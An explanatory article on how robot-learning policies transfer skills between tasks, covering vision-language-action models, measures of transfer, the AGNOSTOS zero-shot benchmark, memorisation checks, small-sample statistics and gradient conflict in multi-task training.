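# Transfer of Learned Skills Between Tasks in Robot Learning, and the Unexpected Capabilities It Can Produce

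## How robots learn tasks, and what counts as transfer

In robot learning, engineers train a robot's behaviour from data instead of programming each movement by hand. For a long time, they trained a separate system for each task. Since about 2022, several laboratories have trained single systems on hundreds or thousands of tasks at once, and some of the resulting robots complete tasks for which they had no training data. This reuse of earlier training is called transfer. Researchers still disagree about how different a new task can be from the old ones before earlier training stops helping, and about whether transfer also produces skills or strategies that developers neither trained for nor predicted.

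### From camera image to motor command

A robot arm in a kitchen might face an open drawer and receive the typed instruction "close the drawer". The task is the goal (a closed drawer) plus the objects, the scene and the robot involved. The policy is the learned function that turns what the robot senses, and any instruction, into its next actions. Today the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights.

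*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy of this kind from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It would handle the drawer task roughly as follows. A network of about 4 billion weights receives images from up to four cameras: one facing forwards, one on each wrist and, on mobile robots, one facing backwards. Each camera supplies up to six frames, one second apart, so the input covers the last few seconds. The network processes these images together with the text and the current angles of the robot's joints. A smaller network of 860 million weights, the "action expert", then produces the movement. It starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into a chunk of 50 consecutive commands, each setting a target for the joints (or, in another mode, for the gripper).

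Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so a chunk lasts one second. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before it switches to a new chunk, which the network has computed from newer images. If the drawer jams halfway, the network therefore computes the next chunk from an image of the half-open drawer. Finally, a simple feedback controller drives each motor harder the further its joint is from the target.

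Other designs differ mainly in their output. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenVLA, an open-source model, as an example of the plainest type. OpenVLA produces seven numbers per time step: three to shift the gripper, three to rotate it and one to open or close it.

The robot uses the same weights for every instruction, and no part of this chain contains a separate rule for drawers. Training that changes the weights for one task can therefore improve or worsen the robot's behaviour on others.

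### Where the weights come from

A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task, either directly or by controlling a robot. In the second case, called teleoperation, an operator moves the arm with a puppeteering rig or virtual-reality controllers while a computer stores every image and command. For the drawer, an operator might push it shut a hundred times from different starting positions. Imitation learning then adjusts the weights until the policy reproduces the recorded commands when it receives the recorded images. Formally, training maximises the average of log *p*(*a* | *o*, *c*) over the dataset, where *o* is the recent observations, *c* is the instruction and any other context, and *a* is the chunk of commands the operator gave next.

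In reinforcement learning (RL), a robot learns by trial and error instead of from demonstrations. A program gives each attempt a numerical reward (say, 1 if the drawer ends up shut and 0 if it does not), and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more probable. This takes many attempts. According to Stulp and colleagues, the image-based policies of the mid-2010s, most of which relied on RL, either needed very large amounts of data or depended on special instrumentation for a single task. Simulation makes it easier to run many attempts, but it does not fully match the real world. Developers also combine RL with imitation. The training data for π0.7 include attempts that an earlier model made during RL, so the newer policy imitates behaviour that trial and error had already improved.

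Few developers now start from random weights. Most begin with pretraining, which is broad training on varied data, and may then use fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on data for one purpose, such as opening the drawers in one factory. To build a vision-language-action model (VLA), developers take a model pretrained on images and text, much of it from the internet, and train it to output robot actions. The model already connects the word "drawer" with pictures of drawers before it is trained on any robot data, so it mainly has to learn movement from that data.

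This recipe is recent. Early camera-guided robots relied on visual features and geometric models that engineers designed by hand. Learned policies replaced much of that work from the mid-2010s, and by 2023 a technique called diffusion policy, which also refines random numbers into actions, could learn a single task from a few hundred demonstrations. Multi-task models developed over the same period. *Transfer Learning in Robotics* (Jaquier, Welle and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google's RT-1 learned over 700 tasks from about 130,000 recorded episodes. The later RT-X project pooled 60 datasets from 22 types of robot arm. Even so, the 2023 survey judged transfer across tasks and environments to be still at an early stage. A 2026 *Science Robotics* article of the same title, by Welle, Jaquier and colleagues, shares four authors with the survey. It called foundation models (broadly trained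 models that developers can adapt to many uses) a promising avenue for transfer across robots, tasks and environments. Stulp and colleagues are a little more reserved, since they expect such models to keep a primary role but doubt that they will suffice alone.

### Transfer as a comparison

A robot that succeeds at a new task has not necessarily benefited from its old ones. Jaquier and colleagues define the aim of transfer as better performance on a target (a robot, an environment and a task) through knowledge from a source that differs in at least one of the three. Whether performance did get better is a matter of subtraction:

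transfer from A to B = performance on B after training on A − performance on B without training on A

For example, suppose that a policy trained on 50 demonstrations of closing cabinet doors succeeds in 60% of its attempts. A second policy, with the same network and the same 50 demonstrations, also trains on 500 demonstrations of closing drawers, and its success rate on cabinet doors is 75%. Transfer from drawers to doors is then 15 percentage points. If the second policy had succeeded in only 45% of its attempts, transfer would be minus 15 points, which researchers call negative transfer. The subtraction measures transfer only if the drawer demonstrations are the only difference between the two policies. If the second policy also had a larger network, nobody could tell which change produced the gain.

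Negative transfer occurs on real machines. Jaquier and colleagues cite experiments with quadrotors, small four-propeller aircraft, in which engineers took a learned model of how one aircraft responds to commands and used it to control another with quite different physical properties. The second aircraft performed worse than under a basic controller with no such model.

For a task without any training data, the success rate is nearly equal to the transfer. A policy with no relevant training at all will almost never fold a shirt, so the term after the minus sign is close to zero. But A now includes everything in the training set, even internet images, and the success rate alone does not show which part of it helped. To find out, developers have to remove some of the data and train again. Ai and colleagues did this twice, once without the 20% of their robot data that had the greatest variety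 of tasks and once without a random 20%. Performance on short untrained tasks fell substantially further in the first case, although both policies had the same quantity of data. This is decent evidence that variety itself contributed, at least for this model and these tasks, though it comes from the company that built the model.

### New scene, new task or new body

The word "generalisation" covers claims of very different strength. When a robot trained to close a drawer is tested in an unfamiliar kitchen, or on a similar drawer with a different handle, the goal stays the same but the scene or the object changes. The policy has to find the drawer in an unfamiliar image, but the push it learned will probably still work.

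A new task changes the goal. A robot trained only to close drawers has no recording of the movement needed to pour rice, so that information has to come from elsewhere. An attempt is zero-shot if the policy receives no example of the task, and one-shot if it receives exactly one. If the example is given in the input and the weights stay fixed, the policy is doing in-context learning. A longer task may also consist of steps that the robot learned separately, such as grasping, lifting and tilting a cup. Combining them for the first time is called compositional generalisation.

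When a skill moves to a new robot body, the goal stays the same but the arms, grippers, joints or cameras change, and the same joint angles put the gripper somewhere else. Different joint arrangements and movement limits often rule out reusing a programmed task even between robots built for similar jobs, according to *How to teach the same skill to different robots*, an article from the Swiss technical university EPFL. Ai and colleagues tested transfer between bodies on a two-armed industrial robot. Its arms are longer and much heavier than those that supplied most of the training data, they stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge, and they take 20 commands a second instead of 50.

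Success with one of these changes is little evidence of success with the others, and researchers draw the boundaries between them differently. Jaquier and colleagues treat a different box or a different piece of cloth as a change of environment. In *Zero-WAM*, a study of robots that follow human videos, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a task as a combination of an action and an object, so putting an apple in a bowl and putting a pear in it could count as two tasks. The 8,600 tasks in their dataset therefore can't be compared with RT-1's 700 without checking how each group counted. In simulation, the *Zero-WAM* team withheld seven of 50 tasks from training on the simulator and call those "unseen tasks". For the real robot, which had practised other combinations from the same families, they claim only "unseen task configurations".

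### How related two tasks are

The word "unrelated" needs the same care. Two tasks can share objects, motions, physics, or only the form of their instructions.

Closing an air fryer with a pull-out basket takes nearly the same motion as closing a drawer. In both tasks, the robot pushes a rigid part straight along a track until it stops. The friction is similar, and the instruction differs by a word or two. A policy that can already close drawers has little left to learn if it can pick out the air fryer in the image, perhaps thanks to pretraining on internet pictures. Closing an air fryer with a hinged lid is less similar to closing a drawer, because the gripper has to follow an arc.

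Pouring rice has much less in common with the drawer task. The robot must grip a container, lift it, tilt it at a controlled rate and stop at the right moment, while loose grains flow and the weight in the gripper shifts. The two tasks still share a short English command, the same cameras and the same arm. This overlap is useful because both tasks begin by locating a named object and reaching towards it. If the rice goes into the air fryer's basket, the task also shares an object with closing the air fryer, but almost none of the motion. So tasks can't all be placed on a single scale from "related" to "unrelated".

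Tasks that look quite different can involve similar physics. Jaquier and colleagues expect experience with tossing a box to help a robot learn to fling a cloth, because both tasks need fast, dynamic movements. They don't expect transfer to help between two fixed arms placing a box on a conveyor belt and a humanoid kicking a ball, and think it might even do harm.

How well a skill transfers also depends on the level at which the task is described. For example, an engineer can copy a grasp from one robot hand to another by copying the joint angles, but only if the hands are built alike. Copying the points of contact with the object requires only that the hands have the same number of fingers. If neither condition holds, the engineer can keep only the goal, a firm hold, and the new hand must learn how to achieve it. Similarly, closing a high drawer and closing a low one have the same goal, even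 though the joint angles are very different. Negative transfer may be more likely at the lower levels, where knowledge is tied closely to one machine and one situation.

As a direction for research, Jaquier and colleagues propose measuring the overall gap between source and target as a weighted sum, *G* = λ₁·*G*(robot) + λ₂·*G*(environment) + λ₃·*G*(task), in which each term measures how far the two differ in that respect. Measures exist for some differences between environments, such as the gap between a simulator and reality, but researchers have not agreed on one for the gap between tasks, and nobody has set the weights.

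A more practical obstacle is that developers often do not know what very large training collections contain, so they cannot say how far a new task lies from the training data. An untrained task is therefore one for which the policy received no training data, as far as its developers can establish. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that π0.7's data may include related skills under another label or as an incidental part of another job, and that appliances similar to the air fryer in their tests did appear in human videos and outside datasets. They reply that remixing familiar pieces is the essence of compositional generalisation, and that the practical benefit is similar whether a behaviour is truly new or a new combination. That is a fair answer for someone who only wants the task done, but it is less useful for predicting which tasks the robot will fail at, because the prediction depends on knowing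 which pieces it already had.

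## How transfer to untrained tasks is measured

To calculate transfer, researchers first have to choose a measure of performance. In reinforcement learning, they usually let the robot practise the new task and measure how much faster it learns. When they test current robot models, they mostly allow no practice and count how often the robot succeeds at untrained tasks.

### Learning curves

A learning curve plots success on a task against the amount of practice on it. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009), a survey of early work, describes ways to compare the curve of a policy already trained on other tasks with the curve of one that starts from nothing. The jumpstart is the gap between the curves before any practice on the new task. Time to threshold is the amount of practice a policy needs to reach a chosen level of success, and asymptotic performance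 is the level at which its curve flattens out.

Suppose a simulated robot practises closing cabinet doors for 100,000 attempts. If its policy starts from random weights, its success rate climbs steadily from 0 to 80% over the first 80,000 attempts and then stays there. If its policy has already learned to close drawers, its success rate starts at 20%, climbs steadily to 80% over the first 40,000 attempts and then stays there.

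| Measure | From random weights | After drawer training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success before practice (jumpstart) | 0% | 20% | 20 points |
| Attempts needed to reach 50% (time to threshold) | 50,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 fewer |
| Final success rate (asymptotic performance) | 80% | 80% | none |
| Average success over all 100,000 attempts | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

Drawer training made no difference to the final success rate, but it cut the practice needed to reach the threshold by more than half. A researcher who looked only at the final rate would miss this benefit.

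The last row is the area under the learning curve (AUC), scaled so that 1 means perfect success from the first attempt. Wołczyk, Zając and colleagues (2021) built a score on it for *Continual World*, a benchmark in which one policy learns a series of simulated tasks one after another:

forward transfer = (AUC with prior training − AUC without) / (1 − AUC without)

In the example, forward transfer is (0.68 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) = 0.38, so the drawer training closed 38% of the gap between learning from scratch and perfect performance. The score can't exceed 1, but it has no lower limit. If a fresh policy averages 0.90 on an easy task and the pretrained one averages 0.70, forward transfer is −2. A few easy tasks can therefore dominate an average over many tasks.

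None of these measures includes the earlier training. If a robot took 200,000 attempts to learn to close drawers, and this reduced the attempts it needed for cabinet doors by 30,000, it would have to learn about seven such tasks before the total reduction matched the attempts used on drawers.

In a zero-shot test there is no practice, so of these measures only the jumpstart remains.

### A zero-shot test with 23 new tasks

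*Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulation in Cross-task Generalization*, presented by Zhou, Ye and colleagues at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, introduced the benchmark AGNOSTOS. It uses RLBench, a simulator with 100 ready-made manipulation tasks. Policies may train on 18 of these tasks, with 200 demonstrations of each (3,600 in all), and then attempt 23 others without any examples of them. Each policy completes three runs of 25 attempts at every test task, for a total of 1,725 attempts.

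The 23 test tasks are divided into two levels. The 13 Level 1 tasks each share objects or motions with a training task. Turning off a lamp, for example, resembles pushing buttons. The ten Level 2 tasks, such as straightening a rope or throwing a basketball through a hoop, share neither. GPT-4o, a language model, sorted the tasks by comparing their descriptions, and three robotics experts checked the result in about ten minutes. The levels therefore reflect how similar the tasks are in meaning more than in movement. For example, the nearest training task to closing a fridge is closing a jar, which has the same verb but needs a very different motion.

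The team tested 17 existing methods and two sizes of its own method, X-ICM. It groups the existing methods into those trained only on RLBench, those pretrained on videos of people, and "foundation" models, which build on large robot datasets or on pretrained language and vision models. Methods developed for other robots were first fine-tuned on the 3,600 demonstrations. The table gives success rates in per cent.

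| Method | Group | Level 1 | Level 2 | All 23 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ICM (72 billion weights) | the team's own | 37.6 | 20.3 | 30.1 |
| X-ICM (7 billion weights) | the team's own | 28.6 | 16.9 | 23.5 |
| π0 | foundation | 21.7 | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| VoxPoser | foundation | 18.1 | 12.1 | 15.6 |
| 3D-LOTUS++ | foundation | 13.6 | 15.1 | 14.4 |
| PerAct | RLBench only | 19.0 | 7.6 | 14.0 |
| SAM2Act | foundation | 13.1 | 15.9 | 14.0 |
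| OpenVLA | foundation | 16.9 | 9.2 | 13.6 |
| RVT | RLBench only | 14.0 | 11.3 | 12.8 |
| D4R-Align | human video | 14.5 | 10.7 | 12.8 |
| D4R | human video | 14.1 | 10.7 | 12.6 |
| Sigma-Agent | RLBench only | 13.7 | 10.7 | 12.4 |
| R3M-Align | human video | 12.9 | 11.2 | 12.2 |
| RDT | foundation | 10.4 | 14.4 | 12.1 |
| RVT2 | RLBench only | 13.1 | 6.7 | 10.3 |
| R3M | human video | 12.3 | 6.3 | 9.7 |
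| 3D-LOTUS | foundation | 3.2 | 9.1 | 6.2 |
| Instant Policy | RLBench only | 4.3 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| LLARVA | foundation | 4.5 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

The same policies do far better on tasks they trained on. π0, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 70.5% of attempts at the 18 training tasks but in 17.5% at the new ones. RVT2's success rate fell from 82.3% to 10.3%. Of the five methods Zhou and colleagues compared this way, RVT2 was the best on the training tasks and the worst on the new ones, so a high score on familiar tasks does not reliably predict transfer.

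Broad pretraining helped less than one might expect. π0 beat PerAct, which had trained only on RLBench, by 3.5 points. That margin may be too high, because the team saved versions of π0 at intervals during fine-tuning, tested each on the 23 test tasks and reported the best score. They chose the OpenVLA and RDT scores the same way.

One task also distorts the Level 2 averages. π0 pulled a USB stick out of a computer in 97.3% of its attempts, which accounts for 9.7 of the 12.0 percentage points in its Level 2 average. It averaged about 2.5% on the other nine tasks. Several methods trained only on RLBench also succeeded at the USB task in nearly 90% of attempts, so the task may require little more than grasping an object and pulling.

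X-ICM works quite differently from the other high-scoring methods. It gives a general-purpose language model examples from the training tasks and asks it to continue the pattern:

1. A separate image model, which has learned to predict the last picture of a demonstration from the first picture and the instruction, compares the new task with all 3,600 demonstrations. X-ICM keeps the 18 most similar.
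2. X-ICM writes each of these out as text. An object becomes a name with a position on a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 cells, and each key movement becomes seven numbers for the gripper's position, its angles and whether it is open.
3. The language model reads the 18 examples, then the new instruction and object positions, and writes the list of movements for the new task. Its weights do not change.

Choosing the examples at random lowered the larger version's score from 30.1% to 25.2%, so most of its lead over π0 does not depend on the selection step. However, the comparison is flawed because the simulator gave X-ICM and VoxPoser the true positions of the objects, while π0 and OpenVLA had to find them in camera images. X-ICM's lead therefore shows that a language model can plan movements for some new tasks when it is given the objects' positions, but not when it also has to find the objects.

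Two teams published further AGNOSTOS scores in 2026, and neither reached 30.1%. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5, Physical Intelligence's successor to π0. It succeeded in 59.1% of attempts at the training tasks and 24.0% at the new ones (28.7% at Level 1 and 17.0% at Level 2), with 125 attempts per task. Its score on the new tasks was 6.5 points above π0's, but the fine-tuning also differed, with 1,000 steps for π0.5 and up to 100,000 for π0. In *Decompose and Recompose*, Zhang, Wu and Han (2026) extended the X-ICM approach by labelling each movement in the examples with a skill, such as "grasp" or "release". With a language model of 7 billion weights, they reached 26.4%, compared with 23.5% for X-ICM at the same size. Their table leaves out the larger X-ICM, which scored higher than their method.

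The benchmark remains in use, for instance in *Frame-Level Temporal Alignment for Human-to-Robot Visual Adaptation* (2026). Its lead author, Jiaming Zhou, and colleagues later tested a policy in the *Zero-WAM* study by showing it a human video of each new task. The policy achieved 47.0% success on seven withheld tasks, against about 17.5% for the strongest baseline. Because the study used a different simulator and gave the policy an example to follow, this result does not measure progress on AGNOSTOS.

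### Telling memorisation from generalisation

A policy can pass many robot tests by replaying a memorised movement. This can happen with LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks, because developers usually fine-tune on demonstrations of the same tasks they test on. The objects start in nearly the same places, so nearly the same movement often works.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changes the objects, their starting positions, the instructions or the surroundings. Models that had scored above 90% on the original tasks scored 0% under some of these changes. Some models reached for the usual spot even after the researchers replaced the target with a different object, and others moved the same way when the instruction was nonsense. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite similar experiments in which a model's actions stayed much the same after the researchers blacked out its camera images.

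A related test, LIBERO-Plus, gives a separate score for each kind of change. The *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (2026) reports that OpenVLA succeeded in 34.8% of attempts with a different background and 28.5% with a different layout, but in only 0.8% when the camera moved. Its average over all seven kinds of change was 15.6%, a figure too coarse to show that OpenVLA almost always fails when the viewpoint is unfamiliar.

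Another check is to run the same tasks in a standard scene and in a randomised one. The *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) does this for 12 tasks. Auriga is software that lets a general-purpose AI model operate a robot without training on the task, and its success rate fell from 52.3% to 45.6%. The learned policies in the comparison lost up to 33.9 points. Auriga's developers also combine the two results (*S* is a score that gives partial credit) into a single number:

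*G* = ½(*S*(standard) + *S*(random)) − |*S*(random) − *S*(standard)|

Auriga scored 56.2 and 49.6, so its *G* is the average, 52.9, minus the gap, 6.6, or about 46.3. The formula penalises inconsistency so heavily that it can rank a worse policy above a better one. A policy that scores 80 and 50 gets a *G* of 35, while one that scores 40 in both scenes gets 40, even though the first scores higher in each scene.

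Researchers can also look for memorisation inside a policy. Zhang, Xu and colleagues blurred random patches of π0.5's camera images and recorded how much its next actions changed. They then calculated what share of the most influential image regions lay in the background, such as on walls, reflections and irrelevant objects. Across all 41 AGNOSTOS tasks, those with a larger background share tended to have lower success rates (a correlation of −0.77, the strongest among the five cut-offs they tried). This fits the idea that the model relies on incidental details of its training scenes, but it does not prove that this reliance causes the failures, because a task's unfamiliarity could cause both.

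To make such results comparable, *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts test conditions by whether they differ from training in what the robot sees, what the instruction means, or how the robot has to move. For a robot that can close a drawer, new lighting is a visual change. The instruction "shut the thing that holds the cutlery" is a semantic change, and a drawer mounted much higher is a behavioural one, since the old movement would miss it. A test can combine several of these changes. In the researchers' tests, existing VLAs struggled with several kinds of semantic change despite their pretraining on internet text.

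An AGNOSTOS task usually changes the object, the instruction and the required movement together, which makes the test demanding but failures hard to diagnose. If π0 fails to straighten a rope, the success rate alone does not show whether the model failed to recognise the rope, misunderstood the instruction or had no suitable movement.

### What a success rate can hide

Tests on real robots are slow, because a person has to put the objects back after every attempt, so the samples are small. *Show-Harness* (2026), for example, reports a test of ten real-robot tasks with ten attempts at each. The uncertainty in such results is easy to underestimate. For a success rate *p* in *n* attempts, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

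(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence

If a robot succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts, its measured success rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%. Eight successes in 10 attempts give the same rate but a wider interval, about 49% to 94%.

Comparisons between two policies are even less reliable. Suppose one policy succeeds in 16 of 20 trials and another in 12 of 20. If both really succeed 70% of the time, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in nearly a quarter of such comparisons. Larger tests are possible but rare. *RDT2* (2026) ran a single picking task 1,000 times to check one of its success rates. At 80% success, that many trials would narrow the interval to about 77% to 82%.

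Even the stated number of attempts needs checking. Zhang, Wu and Han report success rates of 30% and 70% on two of their real-robot tasks, with 25 attempts at each. Neither rate is possible, since they would require 7.5 and 17.5 successes.

Running more attempts at the same tasks also does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. The 1,725 attempts behind each AGNOSTOS score give a precise average, but they cover only 23 tasks. As the USB stick example shows, replacing a single Level 2 task could change a policy's average at that level by almost ten points.

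On long tasks, the success rate per step can be much higher than the success rate for the whole task. If a robot completes each of ten steps with a probability of 80%, regardless of what happened before, it completes the whole task with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 95% per step, the figure is about 60%. A developer who reports only the success rate per step can therefore make a robot that usually fails the task look competent. If the developer reports only completed tasks, steady improvement on each step can look like a sudden jump in ability.

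Many papers report task progress instead, the average share of the task completed. If the robot above completes each step 80% of the time and stops at its first mistake, its task progress is about 36%, more than three times its success rate. The steps of a real task aren't independent, because a robot may recover from a slip, or a clumsy first step may make the second one harder. Zhou and colleagues tested X-ICM on a real robot that had to stack cups, put the stack on a plate and place a mango on top. In 20 attempts, it stacked the cups eight times, got them onto the plate five times and finished once, for a task progress of 23% and a success rate of 5%.

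Partial credit can also reward behaviour unrelated to the instruction. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) presents DreamZero, a model that predicts video of what should happen next together with the robot's actions. It averaged 39.5% task progress on ten tasks absent from its pretraining, including ironing and untying shoelaces. The broadly pretrained VLAs in the comparison also made some progress, but DreamZero's developers noticed that these models often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction. A scorer who gives points for reaching the object would count that behaviour as transfer.

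The DreamZero paper adds that the pretrained VLAs might already have been trained on some of the ten tasks. This problem, called contamination, affects every zero-shot test of a model with a very large training set. If the data include examples of a "new" task, the model may succeed by recall rather than transfer. Contamination more often favours the developers' own model, but here it would have helped DreamZero's rivals, so it does not weaken the case for DreamZero.

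Developers can reduce the risk that a test task is already in the training data, but they can't eliminate it. *RDT2* used newly bought objects in its tests and removed any test instruction that also occurred in the training data. That rules out identical wording, but, as with π0.7, the same task may still be in the data under another label.

Simulated benchmarks only partly ensure that test tasks are new to a policy. AGNOSTOS controls which RLBench demonstrations a policy sees, and Zhou and colleagues excluded 3D-LOTUS from three test tasks that overlapped with its training. But they could not control what π0 or OpenVLA had learned earlier from real robots. For instance, π0's best Level 1 task was closing a fridge, at 85.3%, and a large collection of robot recordings might well include that chore. Researchers can be certain that a task is new only for policies trained from scratch on a small,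 known dataset, and they rarely want to measure transfer in such policies.

### Who runs the tests

Most of these results come from people presenting their own methods. They choose the tasks, the number of attempts, the rule for partial credit and which results to publish. Each choice can favour their own work, often unintentionally, though this does not make the figures false. The π0.5 result on AGNOSTOS is more independent because university researchers with no stake in the model ran the test. They could do this because Physical Intelligence had released the model's weights. Outsiders cannot repeat tests on a model that its developer keeps private.

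RoboArena is an attempt to organise independent tests. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, an article in a robotics newsletter, describes it as a community-run service to which developers submit their policies. Volunteers compare the policies in pairs, and the results determine ratings like the Elo ratings in chess. In the standard Elo formula, a policy rated *d* points above its opponent should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), which is 64% for a lead of 100 points. Comparing pairs makes good use of a small number of expensive trials. Tuning a policy to such a test is also harder because no two evaluations are the same.

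However, the rating only ranks policies against each other. The top-ranked policy might still fail at most new tasks, and an Elo score doesn't measure how far any task was from the training data. Volunteers also have their own interests. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, from the same newsletter, reports that some teams often failed to complete their assigned evaluations, and discusses this as a form of benchmark hacking. Unfinished evaluations can distort a ranking if, for example, teams tend to abandon comparisons that are going badly for a policy they favour.

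*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviews the evidence on 14 practical tasks in industry, households and navigation as of February 2026. For each task, it covers reliability, speed, cost and whether robots could adapt to new objects and places. Rivière and Denain conclude that developers rarely demonstrate or measure such adaptation, that the lack of it is the main obstacle to wider use, and that nobody should assume it unless a test explicitly shows it.

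The best evidence found was for folding laundry and tidying bedrooms. Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.6 model could fold 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. The company also claimed that π0.5, trained on data from about 104 homes, tidied unfamiliar homes nearly as well as a model trained in the test homes. DYNA Robotics showed its robot folding laundry in an office lobby and a car park, and handling new garments, though apparently not new types of garment.

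For other tasks, there was little evidence of transfer. Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a lockbox and a door with a key, but the company did not show it opening any other lock. The robot oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which suggested to Rivière and Denain that it had trained on those locks. Figure's humanoid sorted parcels for an hour with a claimed accuracy of 95%, but Figure did not test it on other kinds of parcel. The humanoid also loaded a dishwasher, but Figure did not test it in another kitchen. No company had shown a robot watering new plants or watering plants in a new place.

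Although Rivière and Denain are independent of these companies, most of their evidence came from company videos, company reports and published papers, supplemented by interviews with roboticists. They could flag unsupported claims but could not repeat the robot trials. They judged adaptation mainly by how robots handled new homes and new objects, not new tasks, which is why π0.5 can do well in their assessment and still fail three-quarters of its attempts at the new tasks in AGNOSTOS. Their closest equivalent to a new task was for a robot that already makes a BLT and a club sandwich to learn to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich from fewer than ten demonstrations. They found no robot that had attempted anything similar.

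## When training on several tasks helps each one and when it interferes

Whether tasks that share one set of weights help or hinder each other depends on the tasks, the size of the network and how much data there is for each task.

### Two tasks, one set of weights

Suppose one network learns to close both drawers and cabinet doors. Both tasks require finding a flat front panel in the camera image, and the layers that process the image can learn this from either set of demonstrations. Closing and opening the same drawer are harder to combine, because the images look nearly alike but one task needs a push and the other a pull. Until the network's output depends on the instruction, training it to push makes it worse at pulling.

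Training measures errors with a loss, a number that falls as the network gets better at a task. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss rises when that weight increases. A training step moves the weights a small distance against the gradient. If *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the gradients of two tasks, a step of size *η* taken for task 1 alone also affects task 2:

change in loss 2 ≈ −*η* (*g*₁ · *g*₂)

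The dot product of the two tasks' gradients, *g*₁ · *g*₂, multiplies matching entries and adds the results. If the sum is positive, training on task 1 also lowers the loss on task 2. If it is negative, the gradients conflict.

A network with two weights might have loss gradients *g*₁ = (1, 0) for task 1 and *g*₂ = (−0.5, 1) for task 2. Their dot product is −0.5, so with a learning rate of *η* = 0.01, a gradient step for task 1 lowers loss 1 by about 0.01 and raises loss 2 by about 0.005.

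Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed removing the conflicting part of each gradient before the step. Their method, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), leaves gradients alone unless their dot product is negative. If it is, PCGrad replaces *g*₁ by

*g*₁ − (*g*₁ · *g*₂ / ‖*g*₂‖²) *g*₂ = (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−0.5, 1) = (0.8, 0.4)

The dot product of (0.8, 0.4) with *g*₂ is zero, so a small step along the new gradient no longer raises loss 2. PCGrad adjusts *g*₂ the same way, which gives (0, 1), then adds the two adjusted gradients. With more than two tasks, it compares each gradient with all the others in random order.

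Conflicting gradients alone do little harm, because ordinary joint training adds them and a step based on their sum may still lower both losses. The table shows this for the example above, and then for a case in which *g*₁ is ten times as large, with *η* = 0.01 for each step.

| Gradients | Method | Step direction (before the minus sign) | Change in loss 1 | Change in loss 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
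| (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1) | plain sum | (0.5, 1) | −0.005 | −0.0075 |
| (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1) | PCGrad | (0.8, 1.4) | −0.008 | −0.010 |
| (10, 0) and (−0.5, 1) | plain sum | (9.5, 1) | −0.95 | +0.0375 |
| (10, 0) and (−0.5, 1) | PCGrad | (8, 5) | −0.80 | −0.010 |

With gradients of similar size, PCGrad improves both tasks slightly more than the plain sum, but partly because its step is longer. With very unequal gradients, the plain sum makes task 2 worse and PCGrad does not. This agrees with Yu and colleagues, who expect harm when conflict coincides with a large difference in gradient size and with high curvature. Curvature matters because the estimates in the table assume constant slopes during the step. If the losses curve sharply upwards, the task with the larger gradient gains less than estimated and the other task is harmed more.

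Yu and colleagues proved that, for two tasks with bowl-shaped (convex) losses, PCGrad reaches either the best joint solution or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. At such a point both projections are zero and learning stops, though they argue that the randomness of real training makes this unlikely. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a rival method, points out that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and that its success depends on the random order of the projections. This dependence suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient is not always right.

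### Gradient projection or a larger network

Yu and colleagues claimed an improvement of more than 30 percentage points in multi-task reinforcement learning. Researchers usually test multi-task methods on Meta-World, a simulator in which one robot arm does up to 50 tasks, such as closing a door, pressing the button on a coffee machine or placing a wrench on a peg. Later work on Meta-World suggests that making the network larger is a simpler way to avoid much of the interference.

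McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, compared a plain network with three specialised designs that limit how much the tasks share. They widened the plain network's three layers, but gave it no more weights than the specialised design it was compared with. On both the 10-task and 50-task versions of Meta-World, with ten training runs per condition, the plain network matched or beat the specialised ones. Widening it beyond that size improved performance further, but by smaller amounts. The comparison is not quite complete, because the team left out extra training objectives that two of the specialised designs normally use.

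The RL method in these tests trains an actor network, which is the policy, and a critic network, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. Shrinking the actor's layers from 1,024 units to 400 or even 200 made little difference to performance, but doing the same to the critic lowered it substantially, probably because the critic has to store separate estimates for every task. McLean and colleagues also found that large networks trained on few tasks showed signs of losing their ability to keep learning, while networks of similar size trained on more tasks retained it.

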